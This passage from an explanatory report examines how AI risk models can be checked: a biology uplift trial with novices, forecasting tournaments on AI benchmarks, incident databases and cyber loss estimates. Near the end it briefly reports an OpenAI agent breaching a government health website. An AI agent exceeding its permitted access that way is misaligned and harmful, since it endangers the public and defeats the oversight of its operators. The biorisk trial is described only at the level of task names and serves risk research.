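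Modellers can also check whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different people supply the estimates. The workshop favoured Shapley values, which divide the total change among the factors. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its increase. In the example above, the higher chance of success accounts for 53% of the increase in harm, the extra attempts for 28%, the extra groups for 13% and the greater damage for 7%. If several groups of experts produce the same order, a government can be more confident about which factor to tackle first. However, the order would stay the same even if every expert overestimated AI's effect on every factor in the same proportion.

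Jackson and colleagues also expect the field to need several competing models. Confidence in a result should rise if models with different assumptions agree on it, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues add that two models might disagree about the yearly damage and still agree on which of three safeguards is best. That agreement would be enough to choose a safeguard, but not to decide whether a risk is below a legal limit.

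Agreement between models is stronger evidence when the models are more independent. Models can all err in the same direction, as they did at Lodi, and AI risk models may share benchmarks, experts and the language model that supplies the estimates. If the errors of five simulated experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as that of 1.7 independent experts.

The most practical proposal is to keep a list of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the modellers are in it. Modellers would then review the affected assumptions when new information arrives, such as the release of a much more capable AI system. The assumption that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders would suit this approach, since surveys and investigations could check it. Modellers can use the list to find out whether a model is out of date, but not whether an up-to-date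 model is right.

As a check, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but with only three falsified values, the result is also compatible with a reviewer who catches as few as 37% of such errors. The test also shows only that the expert can spot numbers that look wrong to experts.

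### An uplift trial as a test of one component

The workshop also proposes testing parts of a model with experiments. An uplift trial gives some people access to AI but not others, and compares how well the two groups do. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the model's estimates before using the results to improve the model, which keeps validation separate from fitting.

The largest such trial in a biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions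 to complete tasks similar to those needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 forecasters made before the trial's results were known. The forecasters were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives their median predictions and the success rates that the trial's designers assumed when they chose the number of participants.

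| Source | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Five people succeeded without AI and four with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, the chance would have been about 0.4%. A risk model that used 27% for this component would have overestimated it about fivefold.

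The trial constrains the ratio between the two groups much less, and a modeller needs that ratio to calculate how much AI increases the risk. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every predicted ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

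The researchers found more signs of an effect when they looked at partial progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks, and used it to estimate a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

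The results depend heavily on what a trial asks people to do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology problems solved at a computer. A modeller who used that figure for laboratory work would assume a larger effect than the laboratory trial supports.

The trial left out other parts of the route to a catastrophe. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems and helped to run the trial, notes that the trial covered only novices. Participants may also have used the AI systems less well than a determined attacker would, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so the result doesn't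 set an upper limit on what later systems can do. METR suggests running such trials every six months, but this one cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year.

It is also unclear how much a result for one component should change the estimate of the whole risk. Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they gave a median of 0.7%. In a model with a single route to disaster, a fivefold increase in one factor would increase the risk fivefold. The forecasters roughly doubled it, perhaps because many outbreaks would not depend on novices, but no trial of laboratory skills can show whether they were right.

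The forecasts tested here came from people, not from the cyber risk models, whose experts answered different questions. But those models rely on the same kind of judgement, and in this case all three groups of forecasters overestimated AI's effect. Murray and colleagues hope to register their models' predictions before future cyber uplift studies, which would test the models directly.

### Can small losses correct estimates of large ones?

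Suppose a model predicts 100 million dollars a year in losses from ordinary cyberattacks, and reliable records show 50 million. Should the modeller also halve the predicted losses from a rare attack that shuts down a country's electricity?

There is a reasonable case for using data from small attacks to adjust estimates for large ones. Both involve many of the same steps, such as breaking into a network and moving through it, and the nine cyber models use the same standard list to describe them. If data from thousands of small attacks showed that experts had overestimated the chance of breaking in, it would make sense to lower their estimate for the large attack too. Experts may also generally expect too much from AI, as they did in the laboratory trial. The alternative is to keep the original estimate, which is not based on any outcome data.

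Partial pooling, the compromise used for regions with few cyclones, shows what this argument assumes. A type of attack with no recorded events takes the average correction for all types. The uncertainty then depends on τ, which measures how much the true corrections differ between types. If τ is 1 on a logarithmic scale, the corrected estimate could be wrong by a factor of seven in either direction. Nobody has the data to estimate τ for the difference between ordinary and catastrophic attacks.

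That difference is also likely to be large, because criminals who want a ransom choose different targets from states that want to cause disruption. In the models by Murray and colleagues, AI greatly increases the number of successful ransomware attacks on small companies but only modestly increases those on large ones. These are estimates rather than observations, but they suggest that even the same crime may need different corrections for small and large companies.

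A wrong correction is dangerous because so much money is at stake. Suppose the electricity attack would cost 20 billion dollars and has a 1 in 50 chance of happening each year. It then adds 400 million dollars a year to the expected loss, four times as much as the model predicts for all the ordinary attacks. Halving that figure would remove 200 million dollars a year on the basis of records that contain no such attack. Ten years without one would hardly help justify the cut, since there is an 82% chance of that even if the original estimate is right.

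Both papers on the method warn about the largest losses. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and experts struggle to account for them when estimating an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these losses separately. A factor fitted to ordinary losses could make the problem worse, as it would have for Typhoon Haiyan.

Correcting a shared step is easier to justify than correcting the total loss. If the 50 million shortfall occurred because companies restored their data from backups, the modeller can learn little from it about an attack on the electricity grid. But if it occurred because a common defence stopped twice as many break-ins as the experts assumed, and the grid's operators use the same defence against similar attackers, the modeller should lower the estimated chance of a break-in for both. The estimates of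 how many attackers would target the grid, and how much damage they would do, should not change until there is evidence about them.

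## AI forecasts that can already be checked

Correcting an AI risk model requires outcomes, and most of the outcomes that forecasters have predicted in advance so far are scores on tests of AI ability. Databases also record incidents in which AI did harm, but their counts measure something different from test scores, and the cost of the harm is different again. Two formulas show how they relate:

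- Recorded incidents = uses of AI × chance that a use does harm × share of harmful uses that get recorded
- Total harm = uses of AI × chance that a use does harm × damage per harmful use

Suppose AI use doubles in a year, safeguards halve the chance that a use does harm, and the press reports 30% of harmful uses, up from 20%. Recorded incidents rise by half, although the number of harmful uses stays the same. If the average damage per harmful use also halves, total harm halves. A forecaster could therefore predict that year's test scores and incident count correctly but still be wrong about whether harm rose or fell.

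### Forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes, which the organisers review in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of those 38 questions were about AI tests. For each of the four, the table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

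| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | Higher score than expected |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | Higher score than expected |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |

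Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But faster progress in language models probably raised all four results together. If they are treated as a single outcome, the ratio is only between 2 and 4.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in hydrogen production and carbon capture. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected 4.50 dollars, but it cost 7.50 dollars. Their median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air by machines were also too high, by a factor of 60 for experts and 32 for superforecasters. Adjusting every technology forecast toward faster progress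 would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made these worse.

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions are a poor test of the ability to foresee unlikely events.

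### Later forecasts

Forecasters often underestimated AI test scores in the early 2020s. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH in an experiment Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. By the second year, the AI experts' forecasts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

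A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 had better results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
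| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. This doesn't show that forecasters in general had learned from earlier mistakes, because the forecasts looked only a year ahead and the participants were unusually inclined to expect fast progress. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

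The same participants underestimated revenue by almost half and greatly overestimated the rise in public concern. An outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling that, as the more optimistic participants might have done, gives only $19 billion. Revenue is a rough guide to how much people use AI, so an error in forecasting revenue would carry over to any forecast of incidents.

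The newest results come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast METR's "time horizon" for the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the best system then had a time horizon of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

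On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. In 18 days the record had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected by the end of December. The public's median was already too low, because the question asks for the longest horizon achieved in 2026 and later systems could only raise it. An earlier wave of the panel made a similar error. Its median forecast for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, was 14%, but AI reached 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

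Most of these errors are in one direction, but SWE-Bench Verified is a reason not to add a fixed amount to every forecast. The size of the errors also varies too much for a single correction factor to remove them, as with the flood and storm models.

### From test scores to danger

Forecasters in the 2025 survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. If the three questions were independent, these forecasts implied an 11.7% chance of that result, slightly less than the 12.5% implied by a 50% forecast for each. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

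OpenAI's levels describe what the company judges a model could help someone do. They don't measure how many people have been hurt. The biology forecasts show why this difference matters. Forecasters wrongly thought OpenAI was unlikely to raise the weapons level, while those who predicted the results of the mid-2025 laboratory trial expected AI to help novices much more than it did. The raised level and the trial result can both be correct, since Epoch AI thinks a later model, GPT-5.2, met OpenAI's standard. Raising every estimate of biological risk to correct the first error would have made the laboratory forecast worse.

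In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on that test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Beating the average expert is easier than matching a top team, but the result shows that AI was not far from meeting the condition.

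Meeting the condition would resolve the forecast about AI capability. The fivefold rise in risk would still be the experts' opinion, because nobody has observed the link between capability and risk. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower risk estimate by 20 to 1.

Short-run forecasting accuracy has not settled such disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, its correlations with views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither the worried nor the unworried forecasters have a better record so far. If all 169 participants were included in the calculation, the standard error of each correlation would be about 0.08, which makes a strong link unlikely. A weak link could still exist, because 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

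### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, records harms and near harms from AI systems in use. Volunteers and editors submit reports, mostly from the press, and the editors number each incident. The highest number on its front page in mid-November 2026 was 1828, which is an identifier, not an exact count. According to Globaia, Stanford's AI Index counted 362 of the database's incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022.

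The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses language models to sort groups of news articles about AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. In November 2026 the monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined.

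The OECD total is about ten times the other database's highest number, but it includes hazards, which involved no actual harm, so the smaller database isn't necessarily missing nine harms in ten. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, give an earlier OECD total of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which means more than a third of the entries were hazards. Those from one week in November included a German official's forecast of job losses over 15 years and Norway's limits on new data centres.

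The incidents in MIT's AI Incident Tracker come from the AI Incident Database, and the tracker uses language models to classify them by cause, type of risk and severity. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents to provide a standard for the models. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. Because the experts agreed so little on severity, the severity ratings are a weak basis for estimating the size of harm.

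### Why the trends mislead

Most entries in the AI Incident Database come from news reports in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such records reflect reporting habits more than how often incidents occur, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial cases. For example, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research showing that press attention per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer.

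Reporting bias could push counts of AI incidents up or down. More public interest brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, each failure is less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, suggests that growing under-reporting probably heavily outweighs the extra attention. The OECD figures in *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) can't show which effect is larger. The number of incidents was rising, but their share of all AI news events was stable. Both counts come from news coverage, so the share can stay level while harm per use rises or falls.

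Incident counts also depend on editors' choices. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the roundup, had searched the local press and worked backwards. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

At least 35 of the 148 incidents happened in 2025. If the AI Index counts incidents by the date they happened, these would raise its 2025 count by about a tenth. One entry concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Türkiye. It was added to the database more than three years after the earthquake and is dated three days before it.

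Duplicates add to the OECD's count. Its system attaches articles to an event for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could therefore count several times.

It is also often unclear how much AI contributed to the harm. The OECD's incidents include 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas, which was introducing AI and outsourcing work to India at the same time. Many titles in the AI Incident Database include the word "purportedly" because nobody has confirmed that the image or video was AI-generated.

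Even a perfect count of incidents would be a poor measure of how much harm occurred. One entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims, while another covers a Florida couple whom scammers targeted with a fake picture of their missing puppy. Mengesha and colleagues found the same problem when they looked for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described large groups of users.

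Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods and comparing the trends, so that any bias that stays the same in both periods cancels out. The method is sensible, but uncertain estimates make small changes hard to detect. If each of the four estimates could independently be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the change in harm per use could be wrong by a factor of four, and harm per use would have to quadruple before an analyst could be confident that it had risen. Where the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

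### Estimating what both lists missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two lists of incidents:

Estimated total = (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) / (incidents on both)

Suppose list A has 100 incidents, list B has 80, and 20 are on both. List A contains a quarter of list B's incidents. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, there are 400 in total. The two lists together contain 160, so 240 are missing from both. The estimate has a margin of error of about 135 from chance alone.

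The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. Press attention breaks this assumption. Suppose there are 50 famous incidents and 900 obscure ones. List A contains 40 of the famous ones, list B contains 20, and each list contains 60 of the obscure ones. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 16 famous incidents and four obscure ones. The lists again have 100 and 80 incidents with 20 in common, so the formula gives 400, but the true total is 950.

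The estimate can instead be too high. If one list relies on English sources and the other on Chinese sources, they will share few incidents, which inflates the estimate. Poor matching does the same. If half of the 20 shared incidents are missed because their titles differ, the estimate doubles to 800.

MIT's tracker can't serve as the second list, because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Every incident in the tracker would also be in the database, so the formula would estimate that no incidents were missing. Similarly, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*, which combines official aviation records from many countries, does not estimate the number of missing accidents, because its sources already include the lists it would use for comparison. For AI, a better second list would come from hospitals, courts or insurers, which don't rely on the news to learn of incidents.

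### Scoring forecasts of incidents and losses

None of the resolved questions described above was about the number of AI incidents a database would record or their cost. A simple forecast shows how such a question would be scored. The AI Incident Database added 101 incidents between August and October 2025, according to an earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025). It added 108 in the next three months and 109 between February and April 2026, judging by the identifiers.

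An analyst who expected the average of 106 incidents to continue, with only random variation, would have forecast between 83 and 129 for May to July with 95% confidence. The actual number was 148. Without the 15 Kosovo incidents, which came from one editor's research, it would have been 133, just above the range. Much of the miss therefore came from that research, and raising the forecast to account for it would have required predicting what the editor would look into next.

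Forecasts of losses are even harder to score because incident databases rarely record costs. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks companies disclose to US financial regulators. When a company's filings didn't mention the type of risk involved in an incident, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left out the cost.

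Cyber insurers forecast losses from single events. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash shows how such a forecast might be tested, although it was not an AI incident. Soon afterwards, the modelling firm CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter estimated it at $300 million to $1 billion. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover 10% to 20%.

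Parametrix's percentages imply an insured loss of 540 million to 1.08 billion dollars, so the three estimates overlap. But all three came from models, so their agreement doesn't validate any of them. Without a total of paid claims for the same companies and types of policy, the outage can't count for or against the models. A total of 700 million dollars would fit all three ranges without showing which model was best, while 200 million would be below all of them. Even a good match would provide little evidence about AI, because the estimates didn't depend on what an AI system can do or how often people misuse it.

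### Corrections that go out of date

An estimate or a correction can go out of date within months. The cyber risk models from October 2025 used 55% as the best score on Cybench, but by the end of 2025 the best score was 82%. Even if the experts had judged the effect of a 55% score perfectly, their estimate would have described an AI system that was no longer the best available.

The number of incidents rises as more people use AI, even if each use is as safe as before, and falls as defences improve. Suppose a model predicted 200 successful attacks last year, reliable records show 100, and the modeller halves all later predictions. If attacks fell short of the prediction because few criminals had adopted AI, the correction will be wrong once more of them do. It may last longer if the cause was a defence that companies had installed and that keeps working.

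The loss of accuracy can be estimated if there is some evidence of how fast conditions change. If the right correction typically changes by a factor of 1.5 a year, in an unpredictable direction, a correction that was exact last year could now be wrong by a factor of up to 2.2 either way, at 95% confidence. One that was exact four years ago could be wrong by a factor of almost 5. With 100 recorded incidents a year, the random error in a single year's count is only about 10%. Adding older years would reduce that error but introduce a much larger one, so the most recent year should get most of the weight.

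New reporting rules can also change the number of recorded incidents. California already requires a few developers to report the most serious AI incidents, and New York will do so from 2027, though neither law requires the reports to be made public. In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent breached a government health website, Australia announced an AI regulator that will require rapid incident reports. If these reports enter the databases, recorded incidents could jump in a year when harm fell. Counting incidents by both the old and new methods for a year would show how much of the jump came from the rules.
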